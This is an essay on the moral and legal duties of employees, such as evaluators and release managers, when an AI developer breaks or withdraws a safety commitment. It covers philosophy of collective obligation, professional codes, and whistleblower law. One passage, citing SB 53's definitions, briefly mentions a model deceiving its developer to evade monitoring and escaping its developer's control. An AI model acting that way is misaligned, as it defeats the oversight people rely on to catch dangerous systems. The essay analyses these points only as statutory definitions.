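Suppose a customer relied on the company's promise, and the release manager then released the model unchecked. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* lets outsiders enforce some contract terms that other people made for their benefit, but it gives them no right to enforce an employment contract against an employee, so the customer could not use it to enforce the manager's contract against him. The *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 Explanatory Notes* use an employer's customer as their example.

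California has no identical rule, but an outsider there must show, among other things, that the contracting parties had a motivating purpose of benefiting her. That would be difficult with an ordinary contract about a manager's pay and tasks. In either place she might sue an employee whose own carelessness injured her, but that claim would depend on the injury, not on the company's promise.

The moral position is similar. The company, not the manager, made her a promise, so she can demand that the company keep its word but can't hold him to a promise of his own. If he tells her, "I'll personally make sure that the check happens," he has made her a promise too, and his employer can't release him from it.

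### What professional codes require

Computing has several professional codes, and they are more demanding than many employees probably realise. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for people who work in computing, adopted its current code in 2018. Three of its provisions bear directly on a safety commitment:

- Members must follow the policies of the organisations they belong to, unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to.
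- They should take extraordinary care to identify risks in machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed".
- They must report signs of risk that might lead to harm, and if their leaders don't act, whistleblowing may be necessary.

An evaluator who belongs to the ACM therefore has a professional duty to follow her company's safety policy, in addition to whatever her contract requires. She may depart from the policy for compelling ethical reasons, but a manager's wish to launch on Thursday is very unlikely to count as one.

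Members of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, agree to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public "paramount" and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger it. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers similarly requires engineers to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if their judgment is overruled in a way that endangers life or property.

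Professional codes are weakest on enforcement. The ACM addresses its code to everyone who does computing work, but it can discipline only its members, and its harshest penalty is expulsion. The IEEE is in much the same position. An evaluator can do her job without joining either body, so expulsion would hurt her reputation somewhat but would not end her career.

A state board has more power over a licensed engineer, because it can take away her licence. But US states generally allow companies to employ unlicensed engineers to work on their own products, and few people in software have ever sought a licence. The national body that sets the licensing exams introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after a total of 81 candidates had taken it. The company's lawyers, by contrast, can lose the right to practise if they help the company commit fraud.

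The codes may not influence many decisions either. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short ethical problems. They detected no difference between the answers of participants told to consider the ACM's code and those of the others. That doesn't excuse a member who ignores the code, because she agreed to follow it when she joined. But it does mean that a company shouldn't rely on its employees' professional codes to ensure that it keeps its promises.

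### Taking part when it makes no difference

On Dietz's principle, the release manager has a reason not to sign off on a breach even if a second manager's approval is enough to release the model. Christopher Kutz supports the same conclusion with a different argument in *Complicity* (2000). One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the destruction. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, each airman would be accountable for almost nothing, although together they destroyed a city. Kutz concludes that someone who intentionally takes part in a harm or wrong that other people do is accountable for it, whether or not their own part makes a difference.

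For Kutz, taking part depends on having a *participatory intention*, an intention to do one's part in what the group is doing. Because Kutz looks at what the manager himself intends, someone who doubts that companies have reasons of their own can still use his argument. It also covers wrongs that do no harm, such as breaking a promise about a model that turns out to be safe.

Kutz mainly discusses who must answer for a wrong after it has happened. But if signing would make the manager answerable to the people the company made its promise to, he already has a reason not to sign.

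Kutz's principle could be too broad. The payments engineer intends to do her part in the company's business, and the release is part of that business, so perhaps she is complicit just by going to work. It seems better to ask whether she intends to do her part in *this release*. She doesn't if she just keeps the payroll running that week, but she does if she switches on charging for the new model knowing that nobody has finished checking S, even though the company would have released the model without her.

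The opposite worry arises in Shapiro's example of the painters, where Baker scrapes off the paint only for the money and doesn't care whether the house gets painted. He might deny that he intended to take part in anything. We shouldn't accept this excuse from a manager who signs only to collect his salary. He knows what his signature is for, and his indifference to the promise doesn't make him less accountable than a colleague who sincerely believes in the launch.

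Gilbert is more lenient towards people who merely belong to the group. She thinks a group's guilt doesn't imply that any particular member is guilty. Some of Rex's followers may have voted against him, or never known what he was planning. They might still reasonably feel what she calls "membership guilt", a painful feeling about what *we* did that involves no personal fault. Kutz needn't disagree about these people, since someone who knew nothing of the plan didn't intentionally take part in it, whereas the manager who adds an unnecessary signature does take part intentionally.

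| Tie | Where it comes from | To whom the employee owes it | Who can release her |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint commitment with teammates** (Gilbert) | Each of them openly expresses readiness | The other parties | All the parties together, unless they agreed otherwise beforehand |
| **Joint commitment to let someone decide** (Gilbert) | The members jointly accept that person's authority | The other parties | The person in authority can usually cancel a particular goal |
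| **Assurance to a colleague** (Bratman) | She leads him to rely on her | That colleague | That colleague |
| **Employment contract** (at-will, California) | Her agreement with the company, and its lawful directions | The company | The company, by changing its directions, or she herself, by leaving |
| **Professional code** | She joins the body or takes a licence | The body, and the public it aims to protect | No employer can, though she can end the body's power over her by resigning |
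| **Duty to avoid complicity** (Kutz) | She would be intentionally taking part in a wrong | The people wronged | In the case of a broken promise, only the people to whom the company made it |

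## Weighing the duty against an employee's other reasons

A release manager's contract, his assurances to colleagues and his membership duty can all favour holding a model back, and he may still have something more important to do. But if the company ought, all things considered, to keep its promise, and can keep it only with his help, it seems odd that he could be right not to help.

### The prime minister and the kidnappers

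David Copp argued in 2007 that a group's moral obligation can conflict with a member's. In his example, an outlaw group is holding a prime minister's child hostage and making demands of her government. Copp suggests that the government has a moral obligation to refuse, but that she has one to give in.

Botting (2011), in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, illustrates the reasoning with a version in which the gunmen threaten to kill the prime minister herself unless she releases a dangerous prisoner. Nobody else in the government has the authority to release him. She has a pro tanto duty to keep him in prison, but her duty to preserve her own life outweighs it. The government itself is not under threat, so nothing outweighs its duty to keep him in prison. When she signs the order, the government acts through her, so it does wrong although she doesn't.

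The philosopher Seumas Miller objected that the prime minister has obligations in two capacities. As prime minister, she ought all things considered to keep the man in prison, just as the government ought to. As a private individual, she has an excuse for letting him go. Copp's original paper answers that after accounting for the duties of her office, we still have to ask "what the people themselves ought all-in to do". Botting adds that "all things considered, as prime minister" hardly makes sense, because it leaves out some of the things she has to consider. Copp and Botting are right, because she has only one signature to give or withhold.

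Kirk Ludwig objects that the prime minister deserves blame for releasing the prisoner, even if blaming her would do no good, because anyone who freely takes that office accepts that public duties will override private ones. Botting replies that Ludwig settles the question by stipulation, because what an office demands depends on the group's rules and on what the group accepts as a justification.

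Each view is partly right about staff. Nobody who takes a job as a release manager agrees to let his child die for it. But he does agree to some smaller sacrifices, such as working late or disappointing a customer, and he can't later treat his reasons for avoiding them as private and unaffected by the job.

Ludwig also attacks another of Copp's cases, in which a prison board votes down better security and a bloody riot follows. Each member who voted against it had a good private reason, so Copp blames the board but not the members. Ludwig asks us to imagine that Ted, one of these members, is the entire board. If we excuse Ted, he says, nobody is left to blame. Botting answers that Ted's excuse belongs to Ted and doesn't pass to the board. This distinction has a practical use, though it sounds like a trick when the board is one man. The board may owe the victims compensation out of its budget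 even if Ted personally owes them nothing.

### The rescue mission

Dietz avoids the argument about offices by using a case in which nobody holds one. You and I are about to rescue two strangers from imminent danger when I learn that my child is in danger too. If I carry on with the rescue, I won't have time to save my child, but you can't save the strangers without me.

Dietz thinks that we together ought to save the strangers, but that I ought to save my child. The number of lives at stake is an *agent-neutral* reason. It doesn't depend on anyone's relationship to the people in danger, so it counts for both the group and me. But the child is mine and not the group's, so only I have the agent-relative reason to save her, and it is strong enough to outweigh both the extra life and any reason I have to do my part. Unlike the person who mixes paint for an abandoned house, I can't say that my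 part would be useless.

We could deny that the two verdicts conflict by saying that nobody has special reasons to save their own children, or that belonging to a group always overrides such reasons. Dietz thinks both claims have unacceptable implications. It would be strange if agreeing to help you this morning meant that I had to let my child die this afternoon. We could also give up group reasons altogether, but then we would lose the best explanation of what the two industrialists did wrong.

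A more promising idea is that my reasons pass up to the group, so that we have a special reason to save my child because one of us is her parent. Dietz replies by replacing the strangers with your two children. Your reasons would then pass up to the group too, and two children would outweigh one. Together we ought to save your children, even though it still seems that I ought to save mine.

In his earlier article, Dietz doubted that an individual's reasons pass up to the group in full. I may have a strong reason to keep my promises, but it isn't clear that every group I belong to has an equally strong reason to make sure that I keep them. He found the idea especially unlikely for people with no previous relationship. A company has a relationship with its staff, and it plausibly has some reason to let an evaluator go to her sick son. But her reason to go could easily be stronger than the company's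 reason to let her, so the conflict would remain.

The last option is to say that the group loses its reason to save the strangers once I have a decisive reason not to help. Dietz answers that surely we ought to save the strangers *rather than* spend the day playing checkers. There is nothing wrong with checkers in itself, so the difference must be that we have some reason to save the strangers. He admits that this argument fails if reasons only ever favour one option over another, because a reason to rescue rather than play checkers would then not imply a reason to rescue, considered on its own. Jedenheim Edling raised the same possibility in objecting to Dietz's principle.

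One can accept the conflict and still hold that a group's obligations are linked to its members'. In *Collective Obligations*, Wringe argues that groups' obligations can give rise to individuals' obligations and explain them. According to Dietz, Wringe deals with cases like Copp's by treating the individual obligations as only pro tanto.

### Three parents and a leaky boat

A group's *obligations* may be more sensitive to its members' situations than its reasons are. Björnsson (2019), in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, imagines fifteen children playing on air mattresses when the wind turns and carries them out to sea. Three of the children have a parent on the beach. Each parent can swim out and save one child, or at least two of them can launch a lifeboat together and save all fifteen. The three parents have an obligation to save all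 the children, even if none of them is willing to help.

Then Björnsson makes the boat look leaky. If it sinks, the parents in it will have wasted their chance to swim to their own children. Suppose for illustration that the boat has a 50% chance of working and that all three parents would have to crew it:

| | Chance that a given parent's child lives | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|
| **All three swim** | 100% | 3 |
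| **All three take the boat** | 50% | 7.5 |

If only the number saved mattered, they should take the boat whenever its chance of working is above 20%, since at 20% the expected number saved is three (15 × 0.2). But each parent has a duty to her own child, and Björnsson assumes that this makes joining the attempt permissible but not required. He concludes that the group has no obligation to save all fifteen. If the members can't be morally required to act in the ways that would produce the result, the group can't be morally required to produce it either.

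Dietz can accept this, because he is asking about reasons. He finds it plausible that the pair in his rescue mission has no moral obligation to save the strangers, but not that it has no reason to, since two lives are worth saving even when nobody is obliged to save them.

Björnsson's argument does not clearly free a company of its obligation to get safeguard S checked if the only person who could arrange the check was at her son's bedside. The three parents in his example met by chance, and he suggests that groups such as committees may have obligations because they come close to being moral agents themselves. A company can also plan for absences. If it gave the whole job to one person and then held her to a standard that no parent could meet, it planned its staffing badly.

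### Thinking as a member and as a parent

Dietz argues that the rescue mission also produces a conflict between two kinds of rationality. Suppose you and I know all the facts and agree with his verdicts.

1. A rational agent intends to do what it believes it ought, all things considered, to do.
2. I believe that I ought to save my child, so if I am rational, I intend to do that.
3. We believe that we ought to save the strangers, so if we are rational as a group, we intend to do that.
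4. We can't save them without me, so we can intend to save them only if I intend to do my part.
5. I would then have two intentions that I know I can't carry out together, and that isn't rational.

So either the group or I can be fully rational, but not both. Dietz thinks this would feel paralysing. I decide to go with you whenever we discuss the rescue, and decide to go to my child whenever I think about it alone.

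Conflicts between a group's reasons and a member's reasons differ from other ethical conflicts. In Sophocles' play, perhaps Antigone ought to bury her brother and Creon, the king, ought to stop her, but neither ends up with the other's intention. Someone torn between morality and self-interest has both kinds of reason, so she can weigh them together. Dietz thinks nobody could weigh my reasons against the group's in this way, because the group's reasons aren't mine, and mine already include whatever reason I have to do my part.

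He is probably right about how this feels, but an employee needn't stay paralysed. If her own reasons already include her reason to do her part, she knows what she ought to do and can tell the others she is leaving. Dietz accepts the common view that nobody can intend to do what they believe they won't do. After her announcement, the group can't go on intending the rescue, so it no longer draws her back. The group still fails to do what it ought, and it may need a new plan, but she can stop changing her mind.

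The conflict also arises only if the group can't act without the evaluator, which is another argument for having back-ups. If a trained colleague can run test T, the company can intend to run it while the evaluator intends to go to the hospital, and neither is irrational.

Chief executives are harder to replace than other employees, and they often decide for the company and for themselves in the same meeting. A company can deal with this by agreeing that nobody takes a decision in which their family or fortune is at stake, but it has to agree on this before such a decision arises. If kidnappers take a prime minister's child to influence a government decision, and she ought to save her child, she has strong reason not to hand the decision to her deputy. If everyone had already known that the deputy would decide, the kidnappers would have had less reason to take the child.

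### What can outweigh an employee's part

Suppose the evaluator's son falls seriously ill on the morning she is due to run T. She should go to him, because her duty to him is stronger than her duty to run T that morning. She still owes the company a short message saying she hasn't run the test, so that nobody mistakes a missing score for a good one. Her son's illness doesn't outweigh this duty, because sending the message takes only a minute.

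The release manager would have an easier choice, because he only has to avoid releasing the model, which he can do from a hospital. Emergencies often prevent people from acting, but they seldom force anyone to release a model. The exception is a launch set to happen automatically on Thursday, which he should cancel, or ask someone else to cancel, before he leaves.

The conflict is harder if the chief executive threatens to fire him unless he releases the model unchecked. If he has savings and could find similar work within a month, losing his job would be unpleasant but not a good enough reason to break the company's word. If his daughter's medical treatment depends on his employer's health insurance, or his right to stay in the country depends on the job, losing it could seriously harm him or someone who relies on him. Whether this outweighs his part in keeping the company's promise depends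 on what the release would do. If the model is harmless and only the promise is at stake, his daughter's treatment could well matter more.

The rescue mission doesn't help a manager justify releasing a model that would probably kill people. In the rescue mission, I *fail to save* two strangers because I am saving my child. It doesn't follow that I may kill two strangers to save her, and most people think I may not. A manager who releases a dangerous model does something to its victims, so he needs a much stronger justification than an evaluator who misses a test. Copp's prime minister is somewhere in between, since she frees a man who may go on to hurt people.

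Promises can conflict too. An evaluator who promised months ago to be at her sister's wedding has a good reason not to run T that Saturday, particularly if the company can wait until Monday. But a sales director who promises a customer the model by Thursday, knowing that nobody has checked S, can't use that promise as an excuse for breaking the company's earlier commitment. Otherwise, the company could escape any safety commitment by promising someone the opposite. It owes the customer an apology and perhaps some money, but it still has to wait until S has been checked.

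Inconvenience, such as a lost weekend, almost never outweighs a duty in Collins's sense, because it isn't special enough. A bonus tied to the launch date is a better reason, since $20,000 could make a real difference to a family. But unlike an illness, the bonus is under the company's control, and the company could move the date with one email. The manager should therefore ask it to do so before he treats the loss as a reason to release the model. If the company refuses, whoever designed the bonus has done wrong by paying people to break the company's promise, but the manager still shouldn't release the model for the money.

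### When the employee thinks the commitment is a mistake

The release manager may have no private reason to go ahead, but still believe that the promise is foolish. He may think that T measures nothing dangerous and that the outside check will waste two weeks, and he may be right. Can he weigh that opinion against his duty, or has the company's decision replaced his own judgement?

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), compares an authority to an arbitrator. Two people who can't settle a dispute ask a third to decide it. The arbitrator should consider the reasons that already apply to the two of them, and they should then act on his decision rather than on their own view of those reasons. If they weighed his decision alongside those reasons, they would count the reasons twice, because his decision already reflects them. In an earlier book, Raz called a reason not to act on certain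 other reasons an *exclusionary reason*.

Raz thinks the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons that apply to you by following their instructions than by relying on your own judgement. Stephen Darwall objects that this isn't enough. A financial adviser may know far better than I do how I should save for retirement, but that doesn't give her the right to order me to save. The objection has less force at work, because the manager has agreed to take directions from the company and only wants to know whether to trust this particular direction.

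Suppose the company's procedure is right about releases 90% of the time, the manager is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 26% of the time. The procedure will be right and the manager wrong 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2), which is about 69% of their disagreements. So if all mistakes were equally serious, the manager would do better to follow the procedure every time, even when he felt sure of himself.

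But the mistakes aren't equally serious. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Then the manager should release a model only if he is more than 99% sure that it is safe. If the company has decided to wait and he disagrees, he would need to be extremely confident to act on his own judgement. If the company has decided to release and he thinks the model is dangerous, he is right in 31% of disagreements, which is far too often to ignore. Raz's test therefore gives him a much stronger reason to accept a decision to wait than a decision to release.

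Another reason for him not to act alone is that the more people can release the model, the more likely it is that one of them does so by mistake. Suppose five managers can each release it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in 2016. If each manager keeps the company's promise only when he agrees with it, the company will break it whenever the most optimistic manager disagrees.

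An employee can follow a decision he disagrees with. On Raz's account, the manager does not act on his own view of the excluded reasons, but he can keep that view and argue for it. He can write a memo explaining why T is useless and ask the board to change the policy. Likewise, an evaluator who thinks the 20% threshold is too high can keep arguing that it should be 10%.

Coyne (2021) argues in *Liberal Theories of Political Authority* that legitimate state authority is hard to reconcile with respect for people's autonomy. The state claims a right that citizens not act on some considerations they find morally important, but respect for autonomy implies that they are morally obliged to act on their moral reasons as they understand them. A company's claim on its staff is narrower, and an employee can usually leave her job more easily than her country. But the problem remains, because an employee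 who is convinced that a release will kill people can't leave the matter to management just because management has decided it.

Raz agrees that authority has limits. People may refuse to accept an arbitrator's decision if he took a bribe, was drunk at the hearing or lacked important evidence that has since turned up. An employee can apply similar tests:

- Did the people who decided have the power to decide? A product manager who announces that the promise "doesn't really apply here" hasn't replaced anyone's judgement.
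- Did they know what she knows? If the board approved the release before the evaluator's last run, she has to tell them the new score.
- Do they know more about this question than she does? A board may be better at judging whether the company can afford a delay and much worse at judging whether T works.
- Did they have a strong interest in the answer? A commitment made two years ago may be more reliable than an exception made on the night before a launch.

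Raz also describes a soldier whose officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. The soldier thinks the order may be wrong, but he believes he should obey because it isn't his place to judge it. He admits that he ought to refuse an order to commit an atrocity. An instruction can exclude ordinary disagreements about delay and cost as reasons to disobey without excluding the fact that people are likely to die.

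Most mistakes are smaller than an atrocity, and Raz distinguishes how *great* a mistake is from how *clear* it is. If you add up thirty numbers, your total could be wrong by thousands and nobody would notice without redoing the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and your total doesn't, anyone can see that the total is wrong, even though the error is tiny. If authority is still binding when it is greatly mistaken but not when it is clearly mistaken, people can reject some bad decisions without redoing all the work. Suppose the model's score on T is listed as 18% in the release order but 81% in the evaluator's log. The manager can know that he should stop and ask without judging whether T is a good test.

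## Acting when the company breaks or withdraws its commitment

On Wednesday, the chief executive tells the release manager to release the model on Thursday. The model scored 35% on test T, and the outside body won't finish checking safeguard S until Monday. The manager mentions the company's promise, and the chief executive tells him to go ahead anyway. A second manager, who can also release the model, says she will do it if he won't.

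### Three answers to the same order

On Dietz's principle, the manager has a group-based reason to wait only if the company will keep its promise once he does. The second manager is going to release the model, so the company will break its promise even if the first manager waits. The first manager therefore has no group-based reason to wait. He still has a reason not to release the model himself, because he would be contributing to the breach. A manager can't get rid of a group-based reason by predicting that he himself will give in. Dietz adds in a footnote that we must leave out the member's own future choice when we work out the group's reasons. Otherwise, what he ought to do would depend on what he will do.

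On the view Woodard defended in 2003, the manager still has a reason to wait, though a weaker one. The best thing the two managers could do together is hold the model back, and waiting is his part in that. Woodard argues that the joint delay can give him a reason even if it isn't going to happen, because things that never happen often affect the value of what we do. For example, taking an umbrella on a wet day is worth more if you would otherwise have got soaked than if, by a fluke, the rain would have missed you. But the umbrella's owner could have brought about the alternative by leaving it at home, whereas the manager can't bring about the joint delay by himself, so we can't conclude much from the comparison.

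On Collins's account, the second manager has more to do. Whatever he plans, his membership duty continues as long as he can still object or find somebody to overrule the chief executive.

He may also have new duties if the company releases the model on Thursday. Collins suggests several duties for members of a group that has failed, such as expressing anger or disappointment, owning up to the mistake or distancing themselves from it, and working to change the group's procedures. These don't depend on anyone being to blame. She adds that even in a large group, a member often has a high chance of making a small difference to how the group responds, or a low chance of making a large one.

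| | What the second manager's plan does to his reason | What he still has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Dietz** | Cancels his group-based reason to wait | Stay out of the breach |
| **Woodard in 2003** | Weakens his reason to wait | Wait, unless something stronger outweighs that |
| **Collins** | Leaves his duty to press the company in place | Object now, and help put things right afterwards |

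All three views count against releasing the model. Collins's view is the most useful to the manager, because the company can still change its mind on Wednesday afternoon and the manager is one of the people who could persuade it.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

The manager should check whether refusing could stop the breach before he decides that it would achieve nothing. If the company needs until Monday to give the second manager access and prepare her for the launch, the outside body will have finished its check by then and the company will have kept its promise. She may also reconsider once a colleague has refused in writing. If there is a 20% chance that she will, his refusal has the same chance of stopping the breach.

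Two managers may each be willing to release a model only because the other would release it anyway. Each can truthfully say that refusing alone would change nothing, even though neither wants the release and a short conversation between them might stop it.

Another problem with the argument is that most employees could use it to excuse almost anything, because most are replaceable. Woodard notes that situations like that of George, the chemist offered a job in weapons research, are common in markets, because somebody else is usually willing to take the job. At best, the argument shows that refusing won't prevent the harm. That doesn't rebut the reason not to take part in it, which Dietz and Kutz defend on different grounds.

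The same thought can stop people from reporting a breach. If five colleagues know about it and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

### Breach or revision?

The chief executive might say that the company isn't breaking its promise because it has changed its policy. An employee can ask four questions:

- Did the people with the power to change the policy decide to change it?
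- Did they decide before the release?
- Does the change apply to later models, or only to the one that is late?
- Can anyone show her the new text?

A one-time exception announced by email fails the third test and probably the first. Anthropic's February 2026 revision, by contrast, was a new version of the whole policy, whatever its merits.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives large developers 30 days to publish a changed framework but doesn't say whether the change can take effect before it is published. So an employee who sees a model released against the published framework may not know for a month whether the company broke its commitment or revised it. A manager should ask for the new version before the release, because if nobody can produce it, it probably doesn't exist.

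A proper revision can end the manager's contractual duty to wait, but not the claims of people who relied on a promise. The duty not to endanger people never depended on the policy at all. What remains therefore depends on what the company originally said and on what the model can do:

| | The model is harmless | The model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The company had only a revisable policy** | At most, fair treatment of people who relied on the policy | The duty not to endanger people |
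| **The company made a promise** | The duty to keep its word | Both duties |

It may be that nobody knows which column applies. Dropping the outside check leaves everyone knowing less about how dangerous the model is, though it doesn't make the model more dangerous. If the company revised its policy the day before the old version would have delayed a launch, that is a reason to examine the model more closely, but it isn't evidence that the model is unsafe.

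### Asking, objecting and refusing

It makes sense for the manager to start with easy steps that he can take back. The first is to ask, by email, who made the decision, on what grounds, and whether the board knows. This may clear up a misunderstanding, as the chief executive might have heard that the check was complete. Having to put his reasons in writing may also lead the chief executive to reconsider, and the manager will have a dated record if the company later fires him. The risk is that the manager treats a well-written answer as permission, or waits politely for a reply until Thursday has passed.

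Next, he can take his objection to someone who could overrule the chief executive, such as a board member. He is more likely to succeed if he names the promise, the missing step and an alternative, such as launching on Tuesday. If the company thanks him for his input and carries on every time, he should stop counting his objections as influence.

The anonymous channel suits an employee who fears for her job. Under SB 53, large developers must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for anyone a report accuses. But *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, warns that companies will probably be able to work out who wrote a report, and that no provision explicitly stops them from trying. If only three people knew about Wednesday's order, anonymity won't protect the manager. The channel is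 also slow, because the law requires only a monthly update, so it works better for reporting a pattern of skipped checks than a launch planned for tomorrow.

Refusing is the only one of these steps that keeps the manager out of the breach. He doesn't need to try the others first if the launch is hours away. He should tell the company that he is refusing, so that nobody thinks he forgot. He shouldn't secretly change the password, because that would take the decision away from everyone else, and the company might need access in an emergency.

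The law also protects the manager less well if he refuses than if he reports. California's general whistleblower law (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024) forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would result in a violation of a statute. This wording helps him because the violation of SB 53 can be the company's rather than his own. But an employee who reports a violation needs only reasonable cause to believe that it happened. The provision on refusal doesn't mention reasonable cause, and the California Court of Appeal held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that the employee must show that the activity would actually have broken the law. If the company had properly revised its framework on Tuesday, or had never put the promise about T in the framework that SB 53 enforces, the manager could refuse for a strong moral reason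 and still have no claim under this provision.

### Whom the law protects

SB 53 gives extra protection to *covered employees*, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The evaluator probably qualifies, and the payments engineer almost certainly doesn't. The release manager might, since LawAI thinks a court could read the definition to include everyone in information security or only part of the safety team.

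To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers, which, among other things, require it to comply with its own framework. She is still protected if her belief was reasonable but turns out to be wrong.

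The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
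- escape the control of its developer or user.

LawAI objects that this threshold is difficult to calculate and will discourage people from reporting. No evaluator can say whether a model would endanger 45 people or 55. But an evaluator often won't need to estimate deaths to make a report. If the framework required an outside check and the company released the model without one, she can report that violation.

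The general law covers every employee, including the payments engineer, but protects only reports of violations of statutes, rules or regulations. An employee outside the covered group who reports a dangerous but legal release therefore has no protection under either law. Neither law explicitly covers contractors, although LawAI points out that AI companies often use them to test models.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*) applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports about violations of the Act. The protection against retaliation began on 2 August 2026. According to AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, contractors and suppliers can use the EU AI Office's reporting channel as well as employees, but the Directive protects people whose contracts fall under EU law. Even for those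 people, artificialintelligenceact.eu reports doubts about how far the protections can be enforced in some member states.

| | SB 53 | California's general law | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | Covered employees | All employees | People who learn of a violation through their work, if EU law governs their contracts |
| **What they must reasonably believe** | That there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | That someone has violated a law or regulation | That the information is true and concerns a violation of EU law that the Directive covers |
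| **Whom they may tell** | The state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Their organisation's internal channel or a competent authority |
| **Going to the press** | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | Protection under certain conditions |

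An evaluator in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but the Directive probably doesn't protect her. She may have weaker protection under the EU's Code of Practice. Kodama and Chen note that companies that signed the Code have promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks from their models, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information.

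If a Californian company retaliates against a covered employee, the rules of proof favour her in court. According to FindLaw's copy of the whistleblower section, she must first prove, on the balance of probabilities, that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. She can also ask the court for a temporary order against the company before the case ends.

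The civil penalty for retaliation is small, at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, although damages could be much larger. LawAI also criticises SB 53 for not protecting whistleblowers' relatives, since Bay Area couples often both work in AI. The general law partly fills this gap by forbidding employers to punish an employee because a family member made a protected report.

An employee who reports a breach faces two legal risks. SB 53 lets a covered employee use the anonymous channel if she acts in *good faith*, but protects her from retaliation only if she had *reasonable cause*. An honest employee with a weak case could therefore use the channel correctly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her. The general law also doesn't stop an employer from acting against someone who reveals trade secrets. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade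 secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation, but the evaluator should still send only what the authorities need to understand the breach. Kodama and Chen recommend consulting a lawyer first, even before using an internal channel.

### Does anyone have to report?

These laws all permit employees to report, but none requires them to. SB 53 requires the developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers must also notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities" under the whistleblower section, but that section doesn't require employees to report anything.

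LawAI points out that a company which discovers a specific and substantial danger doesn't have to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services before an incident happens. The office does receive large developers' summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Apart from those summaries, the state may learn of a danger only if an employee decides to report it.

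She may still have a moral duty to report. Richard De George, a philosopher of business, argued in the early 1980s that an employee is morally permitted to go outside her company if it is about to do serious harm to the public, she has told her superior, and she has exhausted its internal procedures. She is obliged to do so only if she also has evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will bring the necessary change.

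De George's conditions seem roughly right for someone with months to act. They would be too strict for the release manager, who can't exhaust a procedure that takes weeks when the launch is tomorrow. The last condition also makes it easy to do nothing, because a frightened employee can nearly always persuade herself that reporting won't work. But De George sensibly requires that the harm be serious. If the manager knows that the model is harmless, he may report the company for violating its framework, but he hardly seems obliged to risk his career to do so.

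The authorities' powers and speed also matter. LawAI doubts that California's Attorney General has a clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken a law. The AI Office can do more. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August it has been able to request documents, obtain access to models, require companies to reduce risks and fine them. But it may respond too slowly to prevent a release. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it has seven working days to confirm receipt of a report, fourteen to say whether it is competent to deal with it, and three months, or exceptionally six, to report back on what it has done. The model could have been in public use for months by then.

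### Going public

The main attraction of going to the press is that it works much faster. But LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when there may be imminent danger. The EU Directive protects it in a few situations, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time on an earlier report, or if the employee has reasonable grounds to believe the violation poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public.

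An employee can't take a public statement back, so she should be sure of her facts and reveal as little as she can. She can tell the public what it needs to know by saying "The company released this model before the outside check was complete." She should leave out how the model got 35% on T, since those details might help somebody misuse it. She should also check whether the company revised its policy, because a wrong accusation of breach would make her next warning less credible.

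### Exit and voice

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of how members respond to an organisation's decline. They can leave (*exit*) or try to change it from within (*voice*). The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses those who would have complained the loudest. But voice is stronger if the organisation knows that its members could leave. Loyalty helps because it keeps people arguing for a while before they go.

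If the release manager resigns on Wednesday, he takes no part in the breach and shows that he means what he says. He also loses his access to the board, and the company may replace him with someone who approves every release. Resigning without explaining why is worse, because he still loses that access and nobody learns why he left. If he resigns, he should tell the board his reasons and leave proper notes for his successor.

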